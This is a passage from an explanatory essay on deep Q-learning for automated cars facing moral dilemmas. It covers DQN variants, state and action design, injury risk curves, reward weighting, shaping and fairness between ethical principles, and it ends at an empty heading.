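Suppose the target network again gives −50 for braking and −20 for swerving in F, while the current network gives −15 and −25. The ordinary target for keeping speed is 1 − 20 = −19. In double DQN, the current network chooses braking, the target network gives braking −50, and the target becomes 1 − 50 = −49. The method reuses networks that DQN already has, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) points out, and it led to better Atari policies. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction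 as only partial, which is plausible because the target network is an earlier copy of the current one and may share its errors. Ronecker and Zhu confusingly call the ordinary target network "double Q-learning".

Dueling DQN leaves the target alone and changes the architecture. The network splits into two branches near the end. One computes a value V(s) for the state as a whole and the other an *advantage* A(s, a) for each action. The usual way to combine them is

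Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

In F, the true Q-values of −60 for braking and −30 for swerving correspond to V = −45 and advantages of −15 and +15. A crash after braking can then lower V, which also lowers the value of swerving. This is useful when a state is dangerous whatever the car does. The formula includes the average because the network could otherwise add 10 to V, subtract 10 from every advantage and produce the same Q-values.

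For each action, a distributional DQN outputs probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of one expected return. Its training target is also a distribution, made by discounting the returns predicted for the next state and adding the reward. In the parked-van example, keeping speed and then swerving if the child appears gives a return of 1 with probability 0.97 and −99 with probability 0.03. Slowing down and then braking gives 0 with probability 0.995 and −100 with probability 0.005. An ordinary DQN estimates only the averages, −2 and −0.5. The basic distributional version also chooses the action with the highest average, but designers can use the rest of the distribution to make the car avoid rare disasters more strongly.

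### Training without a large buffer or target network

The buffer takes up memory, and the frozen target network delays the spread of new information. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) dropped the target network and the large buffer. Their method, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), runs many copies of the simulator at once and trains on the steps they have just produced, which it keeps in a small buffer. The many simultaneous episodes provide the variety that a DQN gets from old steps.

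PQN relies on LayerNorm for stability, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. The one-weight example suggests why this helps. The weight grew because the input was twice as large in the next state. If both inputs had the same size, the target would be 0.99w, slightly below the estimate, and w would shrink towards 0.

Gallici and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the updates converge if the layers are wide enough and training includes a small penalty on large weights. The proof covers off-policy data, but the updates may not converge to the true Q-values. In their tests, LayerNorm alone was enough in every environment except one designed to make learning diverge.

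On the full set of 57 Atari games, PQN reached human-level scores in 40. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a DQN that combines several of the variants, and trained about 50 times faster, though it needed somewhat more game experience. When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a standard buffer of a million steps, it reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train. PQN did worst in games where rewards are hard to find, and Gallici and colleagues attribute this to ε-greedy exploration.

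These results are good evidence that deep Q-learning doesn't need the large buffer or the target network, but standard teaching still includes both. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents them as the way to stabilise a DQN, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the target network the main approach.

The case for PQN is weaker for moral driving decisions. Gallici and colleagues tested it on games, not traffic, and it benefits from a simulator that can run many copies with little computation. Vakili and colleagues trained on one workstation in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. PQN also discards each batch of experience soon after using it, so a collision that occurs once in thousands of runs would influence only a few updates. A DQN could reuse that collision for as long as it stayed in the buffer.

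## What the network is told and which manoeuvres it can choose

With any DQN variant, designers have to decide what the numbers in the state describe and which manoeuvre each output stands for. These decisions restrict the car's moral choices before anyone has set a reward.

### Object lists, grids and images

An *object list* gives a few numbers for each road user the car detects, usually position, speed and type. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, Xie and Liu (2026) trained a DQN with such a list to cross a junction without traffic lights. Their state has 20 numbers: two coordinates and two velocity components for each of five vehicles. They didn't need to include the type of road user, but type matters on a street with a child and a cyclist, because the two move differently and suffer different injuries. Designers can give each type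 its own input, set to 1 or 0. Numbering the types from 1 to 4 instead would represent a cyclist as something between a pedestrian and a car.

An *occupancy grid* divides the road, seen from above, into cells and records what is in each cell, often with its speed. The grid stays the same size however many road users there are, but more detail takes more computation. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) used a grid of 5 by 11 cells for one of its DQNs. Each cell covered about 4 by 16 metres, so two cars in one cell could look like a single car, but finer grids did worse in preliminary trials. The state contains nothing beyond the edge of the grid.

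Camera images hold the most information, though researchers often simplify them first. The car in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a front camera, but the learning system receives segmentation images, in which each pixel is labelled only with the kind of thing it belongs to. A pretrained network compresses each image into 128 numbers. *DriveMind* (2025) uses a segmentation image of the scene from above, plus the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turn.

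Checking what a network takes from an image is harder than reading an object list. In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) object that systems trained directly on raw sensor data have no explicit model of the world, so their decisions are hard to explain after an accident. This is slightly overstated, because investigators can alter an image and see whether the car's choice changes. An object list still has an advantage for moral decisions, because anyone can see which facts about a person it includes.

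A DQN can drive better with less information. Ronecker and Zhu trained their highway DQN with a full object list, with a list limited to a 150-metre view, and with a grid. In an overtaking test, averaged over three training runs, the car completed all episodes with the limited list, 74% with the full list and 61% with the grid. Ronecker and Zhu consider the grid the more cautious design because its best policy caused no collisions in a second test with oncoming traffic. Averaged over all runs, however, its collision rate in that test was 9.3%, compared with 1.6% for the limited list and none for the full list. Three runs per design and two other cars on the road are too few to establish which design is best.

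### A changing number of road users

A network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of people on a street changes. The simplest solution is to reserve a fixed number of slots. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses four slots for other vehicles, with five numbers each. If a car used four such slots for the nearest people, four adults waiting on the pavement could fill them all, and the network would receive no information about a child slightly further away who is about to step into the road.

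Fixed slots also need a filler value when they are empty, and zeros would often describe a vehicle right beside the car at the same speed. Each slot has its own weights, and four people can fill four slots in 24 different orders, so a network that has learned to brake for a child in slot 1 may have to learn it again for slot 3.

Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, avoided these problems with an encoder that ignores order. A small network φ turns the three numbers for one vehicle (relative distance, relative speed and relative lane) into 80 numbers. The program applies the same φ to every vehicle in sensor range and adds up the results. A second network ρ processes the sum, and the final layers combine it with facts about the car itself:

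Q-values = Q(ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)), own speed and available lanes)

The sum is the same whatever order the vehicles are in, and it can include any number of them. Huegle and colleagues compared this design, DeepSet-Q, with fixed slots, an occupancy grid and Set2Set, another order-independent design that uses a recurrent network. They trained each on 500,000 recorded steps from a simulated three-lane highway and repeated the training ten times. A higher score below means the car stayed closer to its desired speed.

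| Input design | 30 vehicles on the road | 90 vehicles on the road | 30 vehicles, after training with at most six nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet-Q | 215.5 | 126.7 | 213.9 |
| Occupancy grid | 203.2 | 123.9 | 179.6 |
| Fixed slots | 201.6 | 121.2 | 187.3 |
| Set2Set | 165.0 | 110.0 | 150.1 |

DeepSet-Q's main advantage is in the last column, which matters because a car will often meet more people than it usually met in training. But Set2Set did worst, so ignoring order is not enough. The study involved only passenger cars, and a separate safety module blocked unsafe lane changes, so the scores don't measure how well each design protects people. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) extends the method to several types of object by giving each type its own φ before adding the results together.

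Huegle and colleagues mention that the program can take the maximum of the φ outputs instead of their sum. This choice is a technical detail on a highway, but in a dilemma it could determine whether the car can learn to consider the number of people. With the maximum, three people standing close together produce almost the same result as one person, so hardly any reward could teach the car the difference. A sum can also fail to distinguish different numbers of people if φ is too simple. If φ gave only 1 divided by the distance, one person at 5 metres and two people at 10 metres would both add up to 0.2. A second output equal to 1 for each person would separate the two cases.

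### What the state leaves out

A DQN's choice depends only on the state, so anything left out of the state cannot affect it. Suppose that, in the parked-van example, the state omits the car's speed after the child appears. The fast state F and the slow state S then merge into a single state, "child in the road". Keeping speed and slowing down lead to this same state with the same value, so the 1-point reward for progress always makes keeping speed 1 point better, and the car never learns to slow down. It is therefore almost always at full speed when the child appears, so it learns to swerve, and it hits someone in 30 of every 1,000 passes instead of 5. Raising the penalty for a hit from 100 points to 1,000 would not change this behaviour.

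### Personal features and the German rule

Designers may also have moral reasons to leave information out of the network's state. In *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set out 20 rules for automated cars. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry managers. For unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Other parts of the rules require or allow distinctions, so the state cannot represent everything on the road in the same way.

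| Distinction | The Commission's position | What this means for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Person, animal or object | The car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | It has to include the difference |
| Number of people at risk | Programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable | It may include the number |
| Involvement in creating the risk | Those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved | It has to show, for example, who is a passenger and who is a bystander |
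| Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | No distinction in an unavoidable accident | It should leave these out, at least for such accidents |

Some types of road user don't fit neatly into one of these categories. "Wheelchair user" describes how someone is travelling, as "cyclist" does, but it also reveals a physical condition. The car may still need to account for how a wheelchair moves.

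Equal penalties don't guarantee that a car follows the ninth rule. Suppose every hit in the parked-van example carries a 100-point penalty, and children and adults step out equally often, but adults jump back more often. At full speed, braking hits a child with probability 0.6 and an adult with probability 0.25, while swerving hits the cyclist with probability 0.3. If the state includes age, the car brakes for an adult and swerves for a child, so the cyclist is in danger only when the pedestrian is a child. If the state leaves age out, the car always swerves, and the average chance of a hit rises from 27.5% to 30%.

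Read literally, the ninth rule forbids the safer policy. One could argue that it only bans valuing people differently, so the car could still use age to predict how they will move. German law now contains a similar ban, and its wording fits this narrower reading better because it refers to weighting people by personal features.

Under the Commission's fifth rule, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A careful driver slows down more for children because they are less predictable, so a child label is useful in ordinary driving, but it is suspect in an unavoidable accident. A DQN uses the same network in both situations and has no built-in signal that an accident has become unavoidable. Designers could keep the label out of the DQN's state and give it to a separate program that limits speed near children.

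Even then, a person's age may be predictable from other numbers. Suppose the reward deducts 200 points for hitting a child and 100 for hitting an adult, and the state contains height but not age. If 90% of people under 1.4 metres in the simulator are children, the network learns an average penalty of 190 points for hitting a person below that height. If 5% of taller people are children, it learns an average penalty of 105 points for hitting a taller person. Removing the age label therefore reduces the difference only from 100 points to 85.

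Designers can remove height from an object list fairly easily, though not from a camera image. Walking speed may reveal old age, but it has to stay because the car needs it to predict where someone will be. Setting the same penalties for everyone in the reward is therefore a better safeguard than deleting labels, since proxies can then reflect only differences in physical risk. Testers can also change a simulated person's height while keeping their movements the same. If the car then chooses a different manoeuvre, height is affecting the decision.

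### Single controls and whole manoeuvres

A DQN compares the Q-values of all its actions, so designers have to give it a finite list of actions. Xie and Liu's car chooses one of nine accelerations every 0.25 seconds, from −4 to +4 m/s² in steps of 1 m/s². Combining nine accelerations with nine steering angles would need 81 outputs, and halving the step size for both would need 289.

Other designers have the network choose between whole manoeuvres. Huegle and colleagues' car decides every two seconds whether to keep its lane, move left or move right, and a separate program controls its speed. Ronecker and Zhu's DQN picks a target point on the road, and a planner computes a smooth path to it. Because the DQN can pick a new target five times a second, the car can abandon a lane change when an oncoming car appears.

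Single controls allow more varied behaviour but are harder to learn. With nine accelerations to choose from and four decisions a second, a car that explores at random brakes as hard as possible for a full second only once in 6,561 tries on average.

In Isele and colleagues' simulations of junctions with a clear view, one DQN could only wait or go, and once it chose to go, the car drove all the way across. Another could accelerate, slow down or keep its speed, which would let the car stop halfway. It trained on four times as many simulations and also received each car's calculated time to collision. Even so, in four ordinary scenarios it caused 72 collisions in 40,000 trials, compared with 7 for the wait-or-go version.

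### Seeing past an obstruction

The simpler list worked much worse when something blocked the view. An empty grid cell can mean that nobody is there or that the car can't see the cell, so Isele and colleagues gave each cell an extra number that shows whether it is hidden. In this test, the car had to turn left across two lanes with large objects in the nearer lane, and other cars in the simulator could not slow down for it.

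Isele and colleagues compared three DQNs with a standard rule, under which the car waits until its calculated time to collision with every visible car is long enough. The rule and one of the DQNs could also have the car creep forward for a better view. Each run ended in success, a collision or a timeout at 60 seconds.

| Method | Successes with obstructions of 30, 60 and 90 m | Collisions with obstructions of 30, 60 and 90 m |
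|---|---|---|
| Rule with creeping | 84%, 83%, 88% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| DQN: wait or go | 71%, 57%, 26% | 29%, 37%, 28% |
| DQN: wait, creep or go | 93%, 93%, 96% | 7%, 7%, 4% |
| DQN: accelerate, slow down or keep speed | 93%, 89%, 86% | 7%, 11%, 14% |

A marker for hidden cells is of limited use if the car has no action to reveal what is in them. Adding the option to creep forward reduced the collision rate by at least three quarters compared with the version that could only wait or go. In the parked-van example, moving left within the lane could also let the car see the child sooner.

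The DQNs were faster than the rule, but even a 4% collision rate would be disastrous on a real road. The reward probably contributed to the collisions. Isele and colleagues gave 1 point for crossing and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2-second step. If these tests used the same values, a car that waited the full 60 seconds lost 3 points. Without discounting, and if no better gap was coming, even a perfectly trained car would then go at once whenever the chance of a collision was below 36%.

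These results are from 2017 and involve only cars. Xie and Liu's recent junction scenario doesn't test the problem, because every vehicle is visible and the other cars move at constant speed. A marker for hidden cells also doesn't record that the cameras detected a child just before the van hid her. Designers can add her last known position and the time since she was detected there to the state.

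### Dilemmas created by the action list

A missing option can also make a harmless situation look like a dilemma. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a child in the road 30 metres ahead, a motorcyclist 10 metres behind at the same speed and a cyclist in the next lane. The network can only choose to keep the car's speed, brake fully at 7 m/s² or swerve. Keeping speed hits the child and swerving hits the cyclist. Full braking stops the car after about 14 metres, but the motorcyclist, who reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard, hits it from behind at a relative speed of about 25 km/h.

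Partial braking at 4 m/s² harms nobody. The car stops after 24 metres, six metres before the child, and the motorcyclist has enough room to stop as well. The DQN can't choose partial braking because it has no output for it. Its three Q-values are all low, just as they would be in a real dilemma, but a debate over which of the three people should bear the risk would be about a problem caused by a flaw in the software.

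Researchers can check for such flaws by using a separate program to search for a safe way out. Xie and Liu did this for 4,500 starting situations with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines and improves candidate solutions. The search found a collision-free solution every time, so any crash by a trained policy in those situations was avoidable. To find missing actions, the search has to include manoeuvres outside the DQN's list. It also needs a realistic simulator, and Xie and Liu's is very simple because it treats each car as a point.

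### How often the car decides

The time between decisions matters most when someone appears at close range. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead and the car immediately brakes at 7 m/s², it still hits the person at 7.3 m/s (√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 10)), or about 26 km/h. If the car has just made a decision and can't brake until the next one, it has less than 10 metres left in which to brake.

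| Time lost before braking | Distance left for braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 26 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 8.6 m | 31 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 7.2 m | 34 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 6.5 m | 36 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 3.1 m | 44 km/h |

Losing a single 0.1-second step raises the energy of the impact by more than a third. A person can appear at any moment between two decisions, so the car loses half an interval on average, and perception and the brakes add further delays. With a two-second interval, as in Huegle and colleagues' study, the car could hit the person before its next decision, so an emergency system outside the DQN would have to brake.

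More frequent decisions also make the network give less weight to events further ahead in time, unless designers raise the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a crash five seconds ahead counts for about 82% of its penalty at Xie and Liu's four decisions a second, but only about 37% at 20 decisions a second. Designers would have to raise γ to about 0.998 to keep the figure at 82%.

### Continuous control

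Brakes and steering wheels move continuously rather than in nine fixed steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often use DQNs and related methods to choose among separate manoeuvres, but mostly use *actor-critic* methods to control steering and acceleration directly.

An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor takes the state and outputs an action, such as a steering angle of 3.2 degrees and a deceleration of 4.1 m/s². The critic estimates how good the action is. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), one such method, each update changes the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. The program therefore doesn't have to compare every possible action, which would be impossible with infinitely many steering angles. The car in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning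 for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* sets its steering and speed this way ten times a second.

Continuous control would make partial braking available in the example with the motorcyclist, but the car might not learn to use it. An actor improves by small changes, so it may settle on a slightly better swerve and never find the braking manoeuvre that would spare everyone. Xie and Liu adapted DDPG to their nine accelerations and found that it needed the least data of the four methods they compared, but that its training was less stable.

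A finite list also makes a moral decision easier to inspect, because the DQN computes a Q-value for every option the car rejected. Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues describe one policy that picks a manoeuvre from a list and another that sets the exact steering and acceleration. The second policy could then choose how hard to brake, provided that the option on the list is "brake" rather than "brake fully".

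## Turning a moral principle into a reward

A complete list of manoeuvres does not tell a DQN whether hitting a wall is better than hitting a cyclist. Designers have to attach numbers to both, and they usually do so with a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × injury − w₃ × passenger risk − w₄ × damage

Vakili and colleagues use a sum of this kind. Their injury term is a large penalty for collisions with a significant risk of severe or fatal injury. It depends on the collision's speed and who is hit, with higher penalties for pedestrians and cyclists. The passenger term penalises sharp acceleration, harsh braking and extreme steering, and the damage term depends on the speed and angle of a collision. Progress along the route adds a small positive reward.

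Some of the numbers in such a sum come from physics or statistics, while others are value judgements.

| Number | Where it comes from | Value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | The simulator's physics | No |
| Chance of injury at that speed | Crash statistics | No, but the estimate may be poor |
| Kind of injury that counts (death, serious injury or any injury) | The designers | Yes |
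| Weight of one person's injury against another's | The designers | Yes |
| Cost of damage to the car | Repair bills | Only in how it compares with injury |
| Value of progress | The designers | Yes |

Vakili and colleagues tuned their four weights by experiment but do not publish them, so nobody can work out how much extra risk to a cyclist their reward allows in exchange for a lower risk to the passengers. Their passenger term also measures driving style instead of injury, so it penalizes hard braking that saves a child even if nobody in the car is hurt.

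### Estimating harm from impact speed

For the injury term, Vakili and colleagues drew on Martin and Wu (2018), who in *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* estimated a pedestrian's risk of death when the front of a passenger car hits them. Martin and Wu used all fatal crashes in France in 2011 and a random twentieth of all road injuries that year, weighted to allow for mild injuries missing from police records. Their model is a complementary log-log curve, which has the form

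P(death) = 1 − exp(−exp(a + bv²))

where v is the impact speed and the data determine a and b. The speed is squared because the energy of a crash grows with its square. The risk of death doubles between 30 and 40 km/h and is six times as high at 50 km/h as at 30.

When the risk is low, the formula is close to exp(a + bv²), so a sixfold rise between 30 and 50 km/h makes b about 0.0011. With that value, slowing from 50 to 45 km/h before impact cuts the risk of death by about 40%. In a dilemma where the car can no longer avoid a pedestrian, braking therefore greatly reduces a penalty based on speed, but doesn't change a flat penalty for any hit.

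The curve covers only pedestrians, so designers need other data for cyclists and people in cars. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*, fitted curves to German crashes in which each type of road user hit the front of a car. A 10% risk of serious or worse injury corresponded to these closing speeds, meaning the relative speed of the two parties:

| Road user | Closing speed at which the risk reaches 10% |
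|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 29 km/h |
| Cyclist | 44 km/h |
| Motorcyclist | 48 km/h |
| Car driver | 112 km/h |

A car trained with a reward that weights everyone equally will still steer away from pedestrians and towards other cars, because people in cars are harder to injure.

An injury risk curve from one country may be wrong for another. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 American crashes and found that a pedestrian's risk of serious injury reached 10% at 24 km/h. They attribute the difference from German findings largely to taller vehicles. They estimate the risk at 56 km/h to be 52% for a vehicle with a typical car's bonnet height and 91% for one as tall as a typical pickup truck. A manufacturer that used a harm model based on cars for its trucks would badly underestimate the harm they cause.

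The data are also limited. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, so their curve doesn't cover the child behind the van. *Influence of impact speed estimation errors* starts from a curve based on 490 pedestrian crashes, only 36 of them fatal. Crash databases also tend to miss mild crashes, which makes collisions look more dangerous than they are. Researchers try to correct for this by weighting the data or by adding estimates of crashes without injuries, as Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024) did for car occupants in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*.

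Including age in a formula for pedestrians' risk of death raises a moral problem as well as a statistical one. At 50 km/h, with the other factors at their averages, one of Monfort and Mueller's formulas gives a risk of about 6% for a 30-year-old and 20% for a 75-year-old. The age effect narrowly misses statistical significance, but Martin and Wu also found much higher risks for people over 75. If designers put such a formula into the reward and give every death the same weight, the expected penalty for hitting the older person is more than three times as large. In a dilemma, the car would then tend to steer towards the younger person. That would be hard to reconcile with the German Ethics Commission's ban on distinctions by age in unavoidable accidents, even though nobody decided that older people matter more. Designers can avoid this by using one average curve for all pedestrians, but its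 predictions for individual pedestrians will be less accurate.

### The tipping point in the parked-van example

In the parked-van example, a single number, the penalty for a hit, stands for the whole harm model. Call it C, and let it be the same for the child and the cyclist. As before, the car's best response to the child is to swerve at full speed and to brake after slowing down, with hit probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. The child steps out in one pass out of ten, so the two choices in front of the van are worth

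keeping speed: 1 + 0.1 × (−0.3C) = 1 − 0.03C

slowing down: 0 + 0.1 × (−0.05C) = −0.005C

The two values are equal when 1 = 0.025C, so C = 40. The best policy is to keep speed when C is below 40 and to slow down when C is above 40. Raising C from 41 to 4,000 doesn't change the best policy in this small problem, but a car on real streets faces many choices, each with its own threshold.

The number 40 is the 1 point for progress divided by 0.025, the extra chance of a hit at full speed. If slowing down takes three seconds longer, then 1 point equals three seconds, and a penalty of 40 points makes a hit equivalent to two minutes of delay. Few people would agree to that if asked directly. The penalty looks high enough only because the street in the example is so dangerous. If the child stepped out once in 100,000 passes, the extra chance of a hit would be 0.0000025, and C would have to exceed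 400,000 before the car slowed down.

Scaling all rewards equally leaves the best policy unchanged, so only their ratios matter, including the ratio of the child's penalty to the cyclist's. With separate penalties, braking at full speed is worth −0.6 times the child's penalty, and swerving is worth −0.3 times the cyclist's. The car therefore swerves unless the cyclist's penalty is more than twice the child's.

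### The crash rates that published rewards imply

The same reasoning can show what a published reward implies. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving and studied ten closely. For most of the ten, they asked the authors for missing details. For nine, they could estimate the total reward of three imaginary drives, in which the car arrives safely, crashes halfway or stays parked.

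Seven of the nine reward functions gave a drive that was certain to end in a crash a higher score than leaving the car parked, though anyone would prefer to leave it parked. This can easily happen when a car earns points for progress. Suppose it earns 100 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash. If it crashes after half a kilometre, it scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

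To test the other two reward functions as well, Knox and colleagues calculated the *indifference point*, the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Here G is the undiscounted return of a drive. If the crash penalty in the made-up example rises from 20 to 200, a crash halfway has a return of −150 and p comes to 0.6. At that rate, the car completes 1.5 safe trips per crash and covers 2 kilometres, counting the half-trip that ends in the crash. Even with this penalty, a car that crashes every 3 kilometres scores better than a parked one.

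Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates allowed by the nine published rewards with estimates for American drivers. None of the rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still count as acceptable.

These comparisons are rough because the figure for drunk teenagers combines two separate estimates, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply. A car trained with a lenient reward also won't necessarily drive recklessly, because its policy can still learn to avoid crashes if doing so barely slows its progress. But the gap is far too wide for these limitations to matter much. In a dilemma, or whenever driving cautiously takes longer, these rewards would favor the wrong action.

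A practical reason for low collision penalties is that a high one can teach the car never to move early in training, when it drives badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But they object to choosing the final penalty by what trains well. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way fits one algorithm and one simulator, and nobody knows what behaviour it will produce with others. Tuning is more defensible when the car's behaviour changes the designers' minds about what they want. Vakili and colleagues also tuned their weights by trial and error, but they don't say whether they did so to make training work or because they had changed their minds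 about what they wanted.

Knox and colleagues also propose stating rewards in money, which would at least make the trade-offs visible. Suppose designers value a death at $10 million and an hour of delay at $20. Slowing down for three seconds then costs less than two cents and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than 1 in 600 million. In the units of the parked-van example, the penalty for a death would be 600 million points. A DQN would have great difficulty learning from rewards that differ so much, which helps explain why published penalties are so much smaller. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still give too little attention to reward design, including how to combine conflicting objectives.

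### Reward shaping

Crashes are rare and the destination may be minutes away, so a learner can go a long time without informative rewards. Designers therefore often use *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, and possibly in two more. None of the eight they examined closely, out of those 13, separated the shaping rewards from the true reward.

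Such hints can change the best policy. For example, designers may penalise leaving the lane, although a driver sometimes has to change lanes to get away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the parked-van example, with its usual 100-point penalty for a hit, adding a 31-point penalty for leaving the lane would lower the value of swerving at full speed from −30 to −61, just below the −60 for braking. The car would then brake, doubling its chance of hitting someone from 0.3 to 0.6. A reward for progress can also lead a car to drive in circles if it gains points for approaching the goal and loses none for moving away.

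Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designers assign every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state looks. For a step from state s to state s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. The potential must depend only on the state and must be 0 once the episode has ended. Over an episode of two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to the end, the discounted extras then add up to

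[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[0 − Φ(s₁)] = −Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels out, as do the potentials of all the middle states in a longer episode. Whatever the car does, the extra rewards change its return by −Φ(s₀). All the Q-values in a given state therefore shift by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

If designers give the fast state F in the parked-van example a potential of −30, the slow state S a potential of −5 and the starting state P a potential of 0, a car that keeps its speed loses 30 points the moment the child steps out and gets them back after it has braked or swerved. Keeping speed is still worth −2 and slowing down −0.5, but the car learns about the danger much sooner. The first time the child steps out in front of a fast car, the target for keeping speed is already 1 − 30 = −29, so an untried manoeuvre can no longer hide the danger of F.

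If a programmer forgets to add the 30 points back at the end, the hint becomes a real penalty and can change the policy. Even correct shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the same. A network may still fail to find that policy, and shaping can't fix a true reward that treats a hit as equal to two minutes of delay.

### When principles disagree

So far, the principle has been that fewer hits are better, and the only question has been how much delay is justified to avoid them. But reasonable principles can favour different manoeuvres even when everyone agrees on the risks. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, steer into a wall or steer between the wall and a cyclist. The table gives each person's risk of death.

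| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Passenger | Cyclist | Sum | Highest individual risk | Sum if the passenger counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |
| Steer into the wall | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | **0.20** | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Take the third path | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 | **0.10** | 0.34 |

A utilitarian who wants to minimize expected deaths, which equal the sum of the risks, picks the wall. Someone who wants no single person to bear too much risk picks the third path. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that arrangements should be judged by how they treat the worst-off. A manufacturer that favors its customers by counting the passenger's risk double would have the car brake and endanger the pedestrian.

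The utilitarian principle is easy to turn into a reward by deducting 1 point per death. For the manufacturer's principle, the designers deduct 2 points if the passenger dies. The principle of limiting the highest individual risk is harder to turn into a reward, because changing the passenger's weight alone doesn't lead to the third path. The wall has the smallest weighted sum at any weight below 1.5, and braking does at any weight above it. At exactly 1.5, all three manoeuvres come to 0.30.

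The third path can be strictly better than the other two only if the cyclist's death counts for less than the pedestrian's. For example, with a weight of 1 for the pedestrian, 1.5 for the passenger and 0.5 for the cyclist, the third path comes to 0.26 and the other two to 0.30. The car would then take the path that looks fairest, but for an unfair reason, and in another situation the same weights would lead it to put more risk on cyclists.

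### Fairness before and after the event

Another option, which might seem to suit a principle concerned with individuals instead of totals, is to deduct 1 point whenever anyone dies, however many people die. If the three risks on the third path are independent, the chance that at least one person dies there is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.24. The chance for the wall is only 0.20, so the DQN picks the wall again.

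The result could change if the deaths on the third path tended to happen together. In the extreme case, the passenger and the cyclist die only in crashes that also kill the pedestrian. The chance of any death is then 0.10 and the third path scores best, even though each person's own risk is the same as before. The reward therefore depends on how often the deaths coincide, which is irrelevant to the principle it was supposed to express.

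The underlying difficulty is that an expected reward is an average of scores for outcomes. Suppose a car must hit one of two people. It could always hit the person on the left, or it could toss a coin, which seems fairer because each person then has a risk of 0.5 instead of one having a risk of 1. But every toss ends with one of them being hit, so the value of tossing the coin is the average of the values of hitting each person. That average can never be higher than the better of the two values, whatever penalties the designers choose.

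Fairness before the event concerns the risk each person faces, and fairness after the event concerns the harm people suffer. A reward for outcomes can express some ideas about fairness after the event, for instance by penalising only the worst injury in each crash. It can't by itself express fairness before the event, because the simulator reports that a pedestrian died but not how likely that was. A DQN makes this worse by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. If thousands of cars use the same network, they will all put the same person at risk in the same situation.

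Designers can avoid this problem by calculating each person's risk with a harm model and deducting the highest risk from the reward when the car chooses its manoeuvre. In the example, the rewards would be −0.30 for braking, −0.20 for the wall and −0.10 for the third path, so the car would take the third path. However, the reward then depends on predictions instead of what happens in the simulator. If the model estimates the pedestrian's risk at 0.10 but the pedestrian dies in 30% of the simulated runs, training the DQN will never correct the error.

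Adding up risks over several steps also hides how they are distributed among people. Without discounting, a car loses 0.2 points in total whether it exposes a pedestrian and then a cyclist to a risk of 0.1 each, or exposes the same pedestrian to a risk of 0.1 twice. In the second case, that pedestrian's overall risk is 0.19. To tell the two cases apart, designers would have to include each person's accumulated risk in the state and give the penalty only at the end of the episode.

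### The ethical knob

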